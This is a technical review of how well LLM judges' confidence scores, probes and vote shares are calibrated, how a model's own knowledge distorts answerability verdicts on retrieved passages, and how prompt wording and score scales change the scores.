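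The prompt contained the question, the model's answer, a line break, and then a request for a confidence rating that ended in a colon. A model of this type processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break can depend on the question and the answer but not on the later request. If those activations already determine the rating, the model must have assessed the answer before anything in the text indicated that a rating would be requested.

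That is largely what they found. Replacing the activations at the line break with those from a question the model had rated low reduced the stated confidence, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Using activations from a high-rated question raised it. The same swap one token later had no such effect. Blocking the final colon from drawing directly on the question and answer changed the rating in only about 10% of trials, no more than blocking an irrelevant position did. Blocking the route from the line break to the colon changed it in about 21%. This last result appeared only with a short prompt, possibly because a longer one gives the information other routes to the colon.

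The assessment reflects more than token confidence. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But stated confidence was slightly worse than average token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

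So what else goes into the number? Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, suggests that much of it is the model's readiness to stand by its answer. In his experiment, a model answers a question and rates its confidence. Later, it sees its answer again and must either commit, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or abstain. The question is whether the earlier rating is better at predicting this choice or at predicting whether the answer was right:

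```
gap = AUROC for commit or abstain − AUROC for right or wrong
```

For stated confidence, the gap averaged +0.16 across eight models and several datasets and prompts. For token confidence, it was indistinguishable from zero.

Stated confidence could predict abstention better than it predicts correctness even if it were purely an estimate of correctness, so a gap between the two doesn't prove much on its own. Suppose the model abstained whenever its confidence fell below some level. Confidence would then predict abstention almost perfectly, but it would predict correctness less well, because even when the estimates are good, 30% of answers given a confidence of 0.7 are wrong.

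Kumaran tests this explanation in four models that don't reason before answering. He removes from stated confidence everything that token confidence can predict. The remainder still predicts abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it doesn't predict correctness (0.49). If the remainder were further evidence about the answer, it should have predicted both. When he instead removes stated confidence from token confidence, what is left still predicts correctness (0.69).

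The test relies on token confidence being a good measure of the evidence for an answer. That seems reasonable for these four models, where token confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, against 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. It is less reasonable for models that reason before answering, because their uncertainty is spread over the reasoning. In those models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token confidence in four of the seven comparisons where both were available. They still showed a gap between commitment and correctness (median +0.16), so the main pattern holds for them even if the explanation is less certain.

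Neither experiment tested a judge on a supplied passage. If the findings carry over, when a judge outputs "yes, 0.95", the 0.95 is based on an assessment formed by the end of the word "yes", and it partly reflects the judge's tendency to stick with that answer. A threshold on the score would then partly repeat the judge's decision, when the system needs an independent reason to accept or reject it.

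### Comparing the methods

Radharapu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of stated confidence, votes and probes. Their judges read a question and two responses, reason about them, and pick the better one. The table gives the ECE for two of the eight judges. Vote share is the share of ten runs that gave the most common verdict, at the sampling temperature that worked best. The probes were trained on part of the PPE data but not on the other two benchmarks.

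| Benchmark and judge | Judge's accuracy | Stated confidence | Vote share | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness, Llama 70B | 60–75% by subject | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| PPE Correctness, Qwen 32B | 67–96% by subject | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| JudgeBench, Llama 70B | 64% | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench, Qwen 32B | 80% | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench, Llama 70B | 89% | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
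| RewardBench, Qwen 32B | 94% | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probes have the lowest error on PPE Correctness and JudgeBench but the highest on RewardBench, where the judges are nearly always right. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the judges' overconfidence when they state a number. A judge that usually states about 95% confidence looks well calibrated when it is right 94% of the time, but badly calibrated when it is right 64% of the time. The probes learned from harder examples and give lower scores, which are too low on an easy benchmark. Radharapu and colleagues recommend these cautious scores where a false positive has serious consequences. In a retrieval system, scores that are too low lead to needless searches.

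Confidence scores based on votes did surprisingly badly, given that they cost ten times as much. On JudgeBench, they made the Llama judges overconfident and the Qwen judges underconfident, so you can't assume the error will go in a particular direction.

All these scores also rank verdicts poorly, even when their calibration error is low. On JudgeBench, the AUROC for telling right verdicts from wrong ones ranged across judges from 0.52 to 0.71 for probes and from 0.47 to 0.69 for stated confidence. For Llama 8B, the probe had a lower ECE than stated confidence (0.119 against 0.188) but an AUROC of only 0.52. That judge was right 55% of the time, so a constant score of 0.55 would have been better calibrated than the probe and almost as good at ranking.

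Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, found a similar limit in two reasoning models answering factual questions without supplied text. Their probe mostly separated questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. Among different answers to the same question, its AUROC was only about 0.65. Even so, the probe's ECE was 5 to 38 times lower than that of stated confidence. On SimpleQA, where Qwen3-14B got fewer than 7% of answers right, the ECE was 0.661 for stated confidence and 0.075 for the probe. A later section covers whether probes can detect that a passage lacks the answer.

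Xi and colleagues also removed the need to access activations when the system is running. They had the model generate reasoning and answers, replaced the confidence numbers in that text with the probe's scores, and trained the corresponding base model on the result. The new model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.113 on unfamiliar benchmarks, down from 0.542. Training still requires access to the model's internals, but users of the finished model need only its text.

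In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 widely used commercial models on 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, recall of particular words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular Madrid kiosk on a given day. Each model chose one of four options and stated the probability that its choice was right.

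Someone who guesses at random and honestly states 25% gets an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and reporting the chance that a random guess is correct.

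The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as on the quality of the confidence estimates, so the top scores are hard to interpret on their own. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. If it had stated a confidence of 0.827 for every question, it would have scored 0.143. Its better score of 0.103 means that its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. More reasoning helped GPT-5 up to a point. It scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort.

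### Scores for retrieved passages

In Radharapu and colleagues' comparison, judges choose between two responses, and in ConfidenceBench, models answer questions without passages, so neither tests judgments about retrieved text. The closest evidence comes from relevance judging, in which a model grades the passages that a search returned.

Much of this work uses data from TREC, a series of search evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST. TREC's human assessors grade each passage from 0 to 3. A passage that is on topic but doesn't answer the question gets 1, and one that contains some answer, even an unclear one, gets 2. Counting grades 2 and 3 as relevant is therefore close to asking whether a passage contains an answer, though it doesn't cover answers that depend on several passages together.

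*Justification Retrieval with LLMs, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Labels*, by Arampatzis, Perifanis and Arampatzis, describes an entry in TREC's 2025 relevance-judging task that used small open models and took confidence from the token probabilities of the possible grades. It reports agreement with the reference grades barely above chance, with a kappa of at most 0.05, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the verdicts were so poor, we can infer little from their confidence scores about how well the method would work with a capable judge.

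Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, had four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters grade TREC passages. The models often called passages relevant when the assessors hadn't, and their token confidence was little help in spotting these errors. On the 2019 data, Qwen's average confidence was 0.977 when it correctly called a passage relevant and 0.976 when it incorrectly did so. Gemma's was slightly higher for the wrong verdicts. Yu and colleagues also asked the models which of two passages was better, then swapped the order and asked again. The models contradicted themselves on 24% to 45% of the pairs, and in about three-quarters of those cases the token confidence was above 0.95 both times.

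A fixed threshold such as 0.8 would let nearly all of these errors through. The almost equal averages don't rule out that the scores are useful for ranking, because saturated scores could still be slightly higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones (0.9999 and 0.99, for example), but there is no sign that they are.

The newest and most informative measurement comes from *Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which tested several scorers on TREC passages. One was Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. Its vendor promises calibrated probabilities, but on 2,786 question-passage pairs from 2021, only 66% of the passages that Jev scored above 0.9 were relevant. Jev gave 1,006 pairs a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and 158 of those probabilities were wrong. None of the other scorers was calibrated either.

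The ranking was much better. AUROC for separating relevant from non-relevant passages was 0.861 for Jev and 0.878 for pplx-decider, an open model with 27 billion parameters. This is compatible with Yu and colleagues' result because the targets differ. In the invented example, AUROC likewise depended on the target: it was 0.72 for whether the text contains an answer and 0.53 for whether the verdict is right.

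Since much of Jev's error was in the scale, Zhuang and colleagues corrected it with Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, to labelled pairs:

```
corrected p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·x + b)),   where x = ln(p / (1 − p))
```

With invented values of a = 0.5 and b = −0.4, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.67 and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.18. They fitted the correction on 2,257 pairs from 2019 and applied it unchanged to the 2021 pairs, which came from a newer collection. Jev's Brier score fell from 0.213 to 0.147 and its ECE from 0.211 to 0.100. That is a large improvement from fitting only two parameters, but an average calibration error of ten percentage points can still put many passages on the wrong side of a threshold.

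The correction was less reliable on four collections from other domains. Jev's average Brier score there worsened from 0.197 to 0.214. The score improved on two collections of news articles but worsened on a COVID-19 collection and an encyclopedic one. This may be partly because Zhuang and colleagues counted every grade above 0 as relevant on these collections, so a correction fitted to the stricter TREC standard could push the scores too low. An owner reusing a correction has to check it on labelled pairs from the new collection, using the same definition of "contains an answer" that the system will apply.

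## When the model's own knowledge enters the judgment

The verdict should depend only on the retrieved text, but the model's own knowledge can also influence it. A correction fitted on one collection can also fail on another because this knowledge covers more of the answers in one of them.

The model's own knowledge can cause two opposite errors. The opening bridge passage gives a date only for the Golden Gate, but a judge that learned the Sydney date in training may act as if the passage included it and output yes. If the passages give both dates but misprint Sydney's 1932 as 1942, the same judge may wrongly output no because the text contradicts what it learned, even though the text is sufficient.

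### The four cases

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability Across Parametric and External Knowledge*, sort questions by whether the model knows the answer and whether the text is informative. The same grid works for a judge:

| | The model knows the answer | The model doesn't know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The text contains an answer** | Passages giving the opening dates of both bridges. Yes is right, and memory agrees unless a date is misprinted. | A company memo giving the date its new car park opened. Yes is right, and the judge has only the memo to go on. |
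| **The text lacks an answer** | The passage that dates only the Golden Gate. No is right, but memory supplies the missing date. | A memo that mentions the car park but gives no date. No is right, and memory has nothing to add. |

Knowing an answer is a matter of degree, so the grid needs a cut-off. Kim and colleagues ask the model each question ten times without giving it any text. They count the answer as known if at least seven responses are right and unknown if none are, and they drop questions with one to six right responses.

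If a judge outputs yes more often for the Golden Gate passage than for the undated memo, its own knowledge may be the reason. But the two texts also differ in other ways, so a fair test needs better-matched pairs.

### What this does to a confidence score

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all texts contain the answer and the judge outputs yes for 90% of those. When the text lacks the answer, the judge wrongly outputs yes 40% of the time if it knows the answer and 10% of the time if it doesn't. It knows 80% of the answers in a general-knowledge collection but only 5% of those in a company's internal documents. For 1,000 texts from each:

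```
                              General knowledge     Company documents
Correct "yes"                 500 × 0.9 = 450       500 × 0.9 = 450
False "yes", answer known     400 × 0.4 = 160        25 × 0.4 =  10
False "yes", answer unknown   100 × 0.1 =  10       475 × 0.1 =  47.5

"Yes" verdicts that are right 450 / 620 = 73%       450 / 507.5 = 89%
```

An owner who calibrated the judge on the company documents would give each yes a score of 0.89, which would be 16 points too high on the general-knowledge questions. Under the penalties from the earlier example, the system should answer only above 80%, so a yes is enough to answer questions about the company documents but not general-knowledge questions. Adjusting for the share of texts that contain an answer wouldn't help, because that share is 50% in both collections.

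Recalibrating on the general-knowledge questions would lower the average score to 0.73, but a yes is right 69% of the time when the judge can answer the question from memory and 90% of the time when it can't. A correction based only on the verdict can't distinguish these two cases. It would need another input, such as whether the model answers consistently when asked the question without the text.

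### Why grading the final answer hides the error

Suppose the same model also writes the final answer, and is right whenever the text contains the answer or the model knows it. On the general-knowledge questions, the 160 false yes verdicts where the model knows the answer then lead to correct final answers, so the system is right after 610 of 620 yes verdicts, or 98%. On the company documents, it is right after 460 of 507.5 yes verdicts, or 91%.

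Final-answer accuracy ranks the two collections in the wrong order. It is higher on general knowledge, even though more than a quarter of the judge's yes verdicts there are wrong, compared with about a ninth on the company documents.

The hidden error starts to matter when another part of the system changes. If the owner switches to a smaller, cheaper model for writing answers, that model may be unable to supply the Sydney date itself, and it will receive a passage that lacks the date but was judged sufficient. The judge's knowledge may also be out of date, for example when a question asks who runs a company that has since changed its chief executive. And a user who opens the cited passage to check the answer won't find it there.

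### Judges that grade answers

The best evidence that a model's own knowledge can distort its verdict comes from a different task, grading answers. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave thirteen models questions, each with a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate matched the reference. There is no retrieved text in this task, but the right verdict still depends only on material in the prompt.

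The researchers replaced each true reference with a wrong one and wrote two candidate answers per question, one matching the true reference and one matching the replacement. A grader that relies on the supplied reference should be equally accurate with either reference. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of the graders lost when the replacement was a random answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

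| Grader | NQ-Open (search queries) | SciQ (science questions) | PopQA (facts about named subjects) | FreshQA (includes changing facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

GPT-4o mostly failed by rejecting answers that matched the replacement reference. On NQ-Open, it accepted a matching answer 94.5% of the time when the reference was true, but only 26.8% of the time when the reference had been replaced with a wrong one. This error resembles a judge rejecting the passages with the misprinted bridge date.

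The opposite error, which is closer to reading an answer into a text, was more common in the Qwen models trained to reason before answering. On SciQ, the small Qwen-3-4B-think accepted the true answer 76% of the time when the prompt gave a different answer as the reference. When the reference was the true answer, it accepted wrong answers only 3.3% of the time. For GPT-5, a much stronger model, the rates were 8.2% and 4.8%, so it still shows this error to a small degree.

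Lee and colleagues also tested whether the graders' own knowledge caused the loss of accuracy. When a grader's own answer differed from the true reference, they replaced the reference with the grader's answer. The loss nearly disappeared, so the graders could follow a changed reference as long as they agreed with it. The losses were larger when the replacement was a famous person, and smaller for questions about facts that change quickly.

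Increasing model size doesn't solve the problem within some families, but the table doesn't support extending that to capability in general, as the paper does. GPT-5, released in August 2025, nearly eliminated the loss, and Qwen-3-30B-think lost far less than the ordinary model of the same size. Random replacements are also an extreme test. For example, the answer to a question about the best goalkeeper was replaced with the name of someone who had never played football. When the replacements were plausible wrong answers, GPT-4o lost 8 to 22 points and GPT-5 lost at most 1.3.

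*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) reports a similar bias on a much smaller scale. GPT-4o graded 50 free-text answers against reference answers, and two people graded the same 50. Agreement between GPT-4o and the people was 0.79 on average (Cohen's kappa), compared with 0.90 between the two people. In one disagreement, the question was whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. The response repeated a passage that recommended sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous.

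If between a third and half of the labels would agree by chance, the difference between 0.79 and 0.90 is only three or four answers out of 50. The example is also ambiguous, because a grader could object to motor oil on safety grounds without confusing its own knowledge with the reference.

A later revision of the paper added GPT-5.2, but only for answering questions. When told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate with an implausible passage that contradicted its own knowledge than with one that agreed. Sun and colleagues suggest that bias in judges may therefore get worse in stronger models. They also cite a test in which GPT-5.2 was told to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 89.2% with an agreeing passage to 33.7% with a plausible contradicting one. That is the opposite bias, because the model followed the passage instead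 of its own knowledge. The 31-point loss better supports their prediction, but GPT-5's results as a grader count against it.

### How often models follow a text they should disagree with

When models answer questions instead of grading, newer ones usually follow the text. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film, each preceded by a sentence asserting a wrong answer. In a second version, the model answered the question first and then saw the sentence, presented as a new source that disagreed. In two further versions, which used 100 of these questions, the model was told which source to use. The table shows how often each model gave the wrong answer from the text.

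| Model | Sentence alone | After answering first | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |

The models were least likely to follow the text on well-known facts. When Claude answered first, it followed the text for 95% of the most obscure subjects but only 72% of the best-known ones. So if a model drafts an answer and then judges the passages in the same conversation, it may give them less weight than it would in a new conversation.

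The length of the retrieved text may matter too. In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) added growing amounts of irrelevant material around a passage that contradicted what a model knew. As the text got longer, the models answered from memory more often. The study tested only two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, so it isn't clear that the effect would be as large in a current judge.

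These results suggest that a good recent model will seldom reject a text just because it contradicts what the model learned, at least when the text is short and states its claim directly. They provide much less evidence about false yes verdicts, because the text contained an answer in all of these experiments on contradiction.

### When the text lacks the answer

Several results suggest that unhelpful text makes models rely less on their memory. Jeripity Venkata cites 2024 work by Cheng and colleagues in which irrelevant text led six models to disregard known answers more than 60% of the time. If unhelpful text instead made models rely more on memory, we would expect many false yes verdicts.

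*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports a similar result for search agents. The researchers removed every document that supported the right answer and left irrelevant and misleading ones. Six models answered an average of 26.1% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts without a search tool, and 6.2% with a search tool limited to the remaining documents. Yet more than half of the agents' queries used information that first appeared in their reasoning, so their own knowledge still influenced what they searched for.

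Kim and colleagues told Llama 3 70B that it could decline to answer if the text was unhelpful and it didn't know the answer itself. When the text was unhelpful but the model knew the answer, it still declined 43.3% of the time. They count this as an error, because their ideal model would use what it knows. The same sensitivity to the text would be useful in a model that judges whether the text contains the answer.

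A model that sets its own knowledge aside can still be wrong about the text. In *Toward Robust RALMs* (2024), Park and Lee gave models five retrieved documents and told them to respond "unanswerable" if the documents held no answer. When none of the documents contained the answer's words, GPT-4o-mini responded "unanswerable" 44% of the time on Natural Questions and 39% on TriviaQA. It gave the true answer in 2% and 8% of cases, and a wrong one in about 53% on both datasets, so few of its failures to recognize a missing answer came from correct recall. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, one model named an Israeli teenager whom a document described as a "first prize winner" in 2012.

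Some of those wrong answers may have come from faulty memory, and string matching may have mislabelled some of the questions. Still, the result is a reason not to blame every false yes on the model's own knowledge, because a judge can also misread a passage that almost contains the answer. Chen and colleagues' tests of GPT-6 Luna suggest the same, since its lowest score was on invented news stories, where knowledge of real events couldn't have supplied the answers.

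### The nearest thing to a direct test

There doesn't seem to be a published study that gives an answerability judge texts that lack the answer and compares how often it outputs yes when it knows the answer and when it doesn't.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, come closest. They prepared 12 questions about each of 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous topics. They then made ten invented versions of every article, replacing the names, numbers and dates but keeping the structure. Some questions can't be answered from the article, so the model should refuse to answer them.

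If models answer these questions because they draw on their own knowledge, they should refuse more reliably on the invented articles, where that knowledge doesn't help. On questions of this kind that call for reasoning, accuracy on the invented articles rose by 4.2 points for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, fell by 5.5 for OLMo-3-7B-Think and hardly changed for GPT-OSS-20B. These mixed results are weak evidence against a large, general effect. The models were answering questions rather than judging answerability, so the results don't settle whether their own knowledge affects them as judges.

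The same study found a clearer effect when the article did contain the answer. For reasoning questions whose answers changed along with the names and dates, all nine models did worse on the invented versions. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, lost 7 points. But the models' wrong answers on these versions rarely matched the answer from the real article, so Tighidet and colleagues conclude that simple recall isn't the main cause. Familiar material seems easier to reason about even when the model still has to read it. If this holds for judges, the 90% rate of correct yes verdicts in the hypothetical example would also vary with what the judge knows.

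### Training a model to know less

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence scores improve when a model has less knowledge to draw on. They trained pairs of small models from scratch. One model in each pair learned from ordinary text, and the other learned from the same text with most names replaced by placeholders such as PERSON184, so it could learn how language works but very few facts about particular people or places. At test time, names in its questions and passages were replaced in the same way, and a program put the real names back into its answers.

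The method removed most factual recall. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, it lowered accuracy on LAMA, a test of factual knowledge, from 33.8% to 3.7% when the model had no text to consult. When the model was given the relevant text, the method raised accuracy from 38.9% to 45.6%.

Confidence on questions about a text also became more reliable. With 20 billion tokens of training data, ECE fell from 0.104 to 0.076 and the Brier score from 0.198 to 0.171, while AUROC rose from 0.768 to 0.806. The gains were similar with less training data. Cohen and colleagues also damaged the training text in other ways, such as masking random words or shuffling names, but these brought only marginal benefits. This makes it more likely that the gains came from the loss of factual knowledge.

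The experiment compared the probability of an answer's first token with whether the answer was right. It shows that suppressing recall can improve calibration when a model works from a text, but it didn't test verdicts on whether the text contains an answer. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, and the owner of a judge built on a commercial model can't retrain it this way. It would be easier to put placeholders in the question and passages without retraining the judge, but an ordinary model might handle such input badly, so the owner would have to test it first.

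### How to measure the effect of own knowledge

The simplest control, often called a closed-book test, is to ask the judge each question without the text. The owner can then compare the judge's false yes rate on questions it answered correctly with its rate on questions it didn't. Asking each question several times is better, because a single correct answer may be a lucky guess. But the comparison can mislead, because questions a model can answer tend to involve famous subjects, and texts about those subjects may contain more near misses than texts about obscure ones.

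Deleting the sentence that contains the answer avoids this problem, because the question and most of the text stay the same. A judge that relies on the text should change its verdict from yes to no. The owner has to check that the remaining text no longer implies the answer, and should fill the gap with a harmless sentence of similar length. If the verdict stays at yes, this test alone can't show whether the judge used its own knowledge or read the text carelessly.

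Another approach is to use documents the model can't have seen. A company can use internal files that it has never published. RepLiQA, a question-answering dataset, uses invented documents. The questions in *LiveBrowseComp* depend on obscure facts from the 90 days before it was built, and every agent tested answered fewer than 2% of them without searching. Public tests like these go out of date quickly, because later models may train on the documents or the news the questions are based on.

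Changing facts in a real document also keeps a model from answering correctly from memory, but the changes have to be believable. Jeripity Venkata found that some of Llama's failures to follow the text came from absurd replacements, such as an Assyrian king as the father of the US senator Rand Paul. Changing only one name may also make a document contradict itself. *MemoReason* therefore changes all the names and numbers together and uses rules to keep totals, dates and the order of events consistent.

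The strongest design combines these controls. Each question gets four texts:

| Version | With the answer sentence | Without the answer sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Real bridges | yes is right | no is right, but memory can supply the date |
| Invented bridges | yes is right | no is right, and memory can't help |

With the hypothetical rates from earlier, the judge would wrongly output yes for 40% of the texts about real bridges that lack the answer sentence, and for 10% of those about invented bridges. The 30-point difference estimates the effect of the judge's own knowledge, and the 10% estimates how often it misreads the text. The two versions with the answer sentence test whether the invented names themselves affect the output. If the judge also outputs yes less often for invented bridges when the answer is there, part of the 30 points may come from the unfamiliar names. A closed-book test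 on the real questions would confirm that the judge knew the dates.

### Telling the judge to use only the text

Prompts often tell the model not to use outside knowledge. The prompt in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026), for example, tells it to answer only from the supplied passages and, if they are insufficient, to respond "I don't know" rather than guess.

Instructing graders to rely on the reference helped but didn't fix the problem. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to base its verdict solely on the reference, its loss of accuracy under random replacements fell from 37.3 to 22.5 points on NQ-Open and from 48.7 to 34.1 on SciQ. With plausible replacements, where the loss was already smaller, the instruction reduced it by no more than 2 points. Asking GPT-4o to reason first increased the loss under random replacements on three of the four datasets. In 50 cases where reasoning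 had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, the model always cited its own knowledge against the reference in its written reasoning.

In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, all five models followed the document 100% of the time when told to use only the document. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini had almost always done so without the instruction. The result means more for Llama, which had followed the document for only 72% of the best-known subjects without it. But every document stated an answer, so the models could obey the instruction by copying that answer, which is easier than noticing that a familiar fact is missing.

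Telling a model more forcefully to use the passage doesn't seem to help much. Sun and colleagues tested the instructions "Try to answer based on", "Answer the question based only on" and "You MUST strictly and exclusively use" on two 7-billion-parameter models. When Mistral had to answer from a plausible passage that contradicted its knowledge, its accuracy was 57.8% with the weakest wording and 53.9% with the strongest. OLMo2's average across all tasks fell from 45.2% to 30.8%.

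A judge also can't follow "Use only the text" literally. To answer the bridge question from the two dates, it has to know that 1932 comes before 1937. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), a study of how to label unsupported claims in summaries, offers a more workable rule. It distinguishes knowledge of language, which it treats as part of reading the document, from knowledge of the world. A claim must follow from the document to count as supported, but the document doesn't have to state it outright. A prompt for an answerability judge could likewise allow arithmetic and ordinary inference, but forbid the judge to fill in missing facts about the people, places or events in the question.

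Some prompts instead let the judge use its own knowledge. *WinSyn* (2026), a system for evaluating question answering on company documents, has a judge check whether the retrieved passages support each claim in an answer, but its prompt also tells the judge to mark common knowledge as supported. That is sensible if the aim is to avoid flagging trivial statements, but a judge could easily treat the opening date of a famous bridge as common knowledge. Reusing this wording to judge answerability would risk the error that "use only the text" is meant to prevent.

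### Requiring a quotation

A prompt can also require the judge to support each yes with evidence from the text. *FaithLens* (2025) does this in its prompt for checking whether a document supports a statement.

An answerability judge could be required to give an exact quotation for every fact the answer needs. From the opening bridge passage, the judge could quote the Golden Gate's date but not Sydney's. A simple program could then check that each quotation appears in the passage, which would catch a date that the judge had supplied from memory and presented as a quotation.

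The program can't check whether a genuine quotation supports the answer. A judge that learned the Sydney date in training could quote the sentence about the arch's 503-metre span and still output yes. A second model could check whether the quotations are enough, but it may have learned the date too. Requiring quotations might also make the judge reject texts that support an answer only through several steps of reasoning. And it wouldn't stop a judge from rejecting a misprinted date, because a judge that outputs no has nothing to quote.

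Nobody seems to have published a test of whether requiring quotations reduces false yes verdicts in answerability judges. The four versions of the bridge text would test this. If quotations work as intended, the false yes rate should fall most on the texts about real bridges that lack the answer sentence, while the rate of correct yes verdicts stays about the same.

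## How the wording of the prompt changes the score

The judge's score can also change after much smaller prompt edits than requiring quotations, such as asking for a number out of 20 instead of 100 or adding a sentence about being careful. An edit can change the verdict, the number attached to the same verdict, or how well the scores rank texts that contain an answer above texts that lack one. The system's owner should respond differently in each case, but the average score doesn't show which has happened.

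### Four texts under four wordings

In this invented example, a judge scores the same four texts under four wordings of the prompt. A score of 0.5 or more counts as a yes.

| Wording | Text 1 (has answer) | Text 2 (has answer) | Text 3 (lacks answer) | Text 4 (lacks answer) | "Yes" verdicts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.75 |
| Lower numbers | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.75 |
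| Stricter verdicts | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1, 3 | 0.75 |
| Better ranking | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 |

The wording that lowers the scores doesn't change the verdicts or the order of the texts, so recalibrating on labelled pairs would undo its effect. The stricter wording changes one verdict. It wrongly rejects text 2, which has the answer, and still accepts text 3, which doesn't. Raising the threshold on the original scores from 0.5 to 0.8 would have given the same verdicts. Only the last wording scores both texts with an answer above both texts without one. No threshold on the original scores could have separated them.

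Afrin and Shihab prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) that a rewording, like recalibration, leaves AUROC unchanged if it keeps the scores in the same order. An owner can check this by scoring the same texts with both wordings and comparing the orders. If the orders match, the two wordings separate texts that contain the answer from texts that don't equally well, even if the scores themselves differ.

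### Three versions of an answerability prompt

```
A.  Do the passages contain enough information to answer the question?
    Write yes or no, then the probability that they do, from 0 to 100.
```

B.  Do the passages contain enough information to answer the question?
    Write yes or no, then the probability that they do, as a whole number
    from 0 to 20 (0 = they certainly don't, 20 = they certainly do).

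C.  Do the passages contain enough information to answer the question?
    Be careful: passages on the right topic often lack a necessary fact.
    If any such fact is missing, the answer is no.
    Write yes or no, then the probability that they do, from 0 to 100.
```

Version B changes only how the judge reports its score, so it should mostly affect the numbers, while Version C should mostly affect the verdicts. Version C would improve the ranking only if it made the judge flag real gaps, such as the missing Sydney date, more often than it made the judge wrongly flag gaps in complete texts. These are predictions, because the evidence below comes from related tasks.

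All three versions ask for a probability because "confidence" is ambiguous. Many prompts that ask for confidence define 0 as "no confidence at all", so a judge that can't tell whether the passages are sufficient could reasonably write 0, or 50 because a guess between yes and no is right half the time.

A model's stated confidence can change while its answer stays the same. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had two models with 3 billion parameters answer factual questions and then rate their confidence in a separate step. Adjusting about ten internal components during the second step cut the ECE of Llama 3.2 3B on one dataset from 0.570 to as low as 0.018. This doesn't show that the scores got better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because lowering every score would also reduce the ECE of a model that is overconfident and often wrong.

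### The scale

In *Beyond 0–100*, an updated version of *Rescaling confidence*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested confidence scales on six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered questions on knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions without any supplied text. On the usual 0 to 100 scale, three values made up 78% to 92% of each model's replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers.

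Gemini gave a score of 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. It was right on 78% of all questions, so it must have been right on about 76% of the ones it scored lower. A score of 100 therefore did very little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When scores bunch at a few values, an owner also can't adjust a threshold finely. If nearly all of a judge's scores are 90, 95 or 100, thresholds of 91 and 94 give almost the same decisions.

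Dai and Wang got better confidence scores from all six models, and from a seventh added as a check, when they used a scale from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100. Their main measure, metacognitive efficiency, is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, relative to how well they could have given the model's performance on the task. A value of 1 means no information was lost. The narrower scale raised it from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2, from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini, and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse and did worse than 0 to 100.

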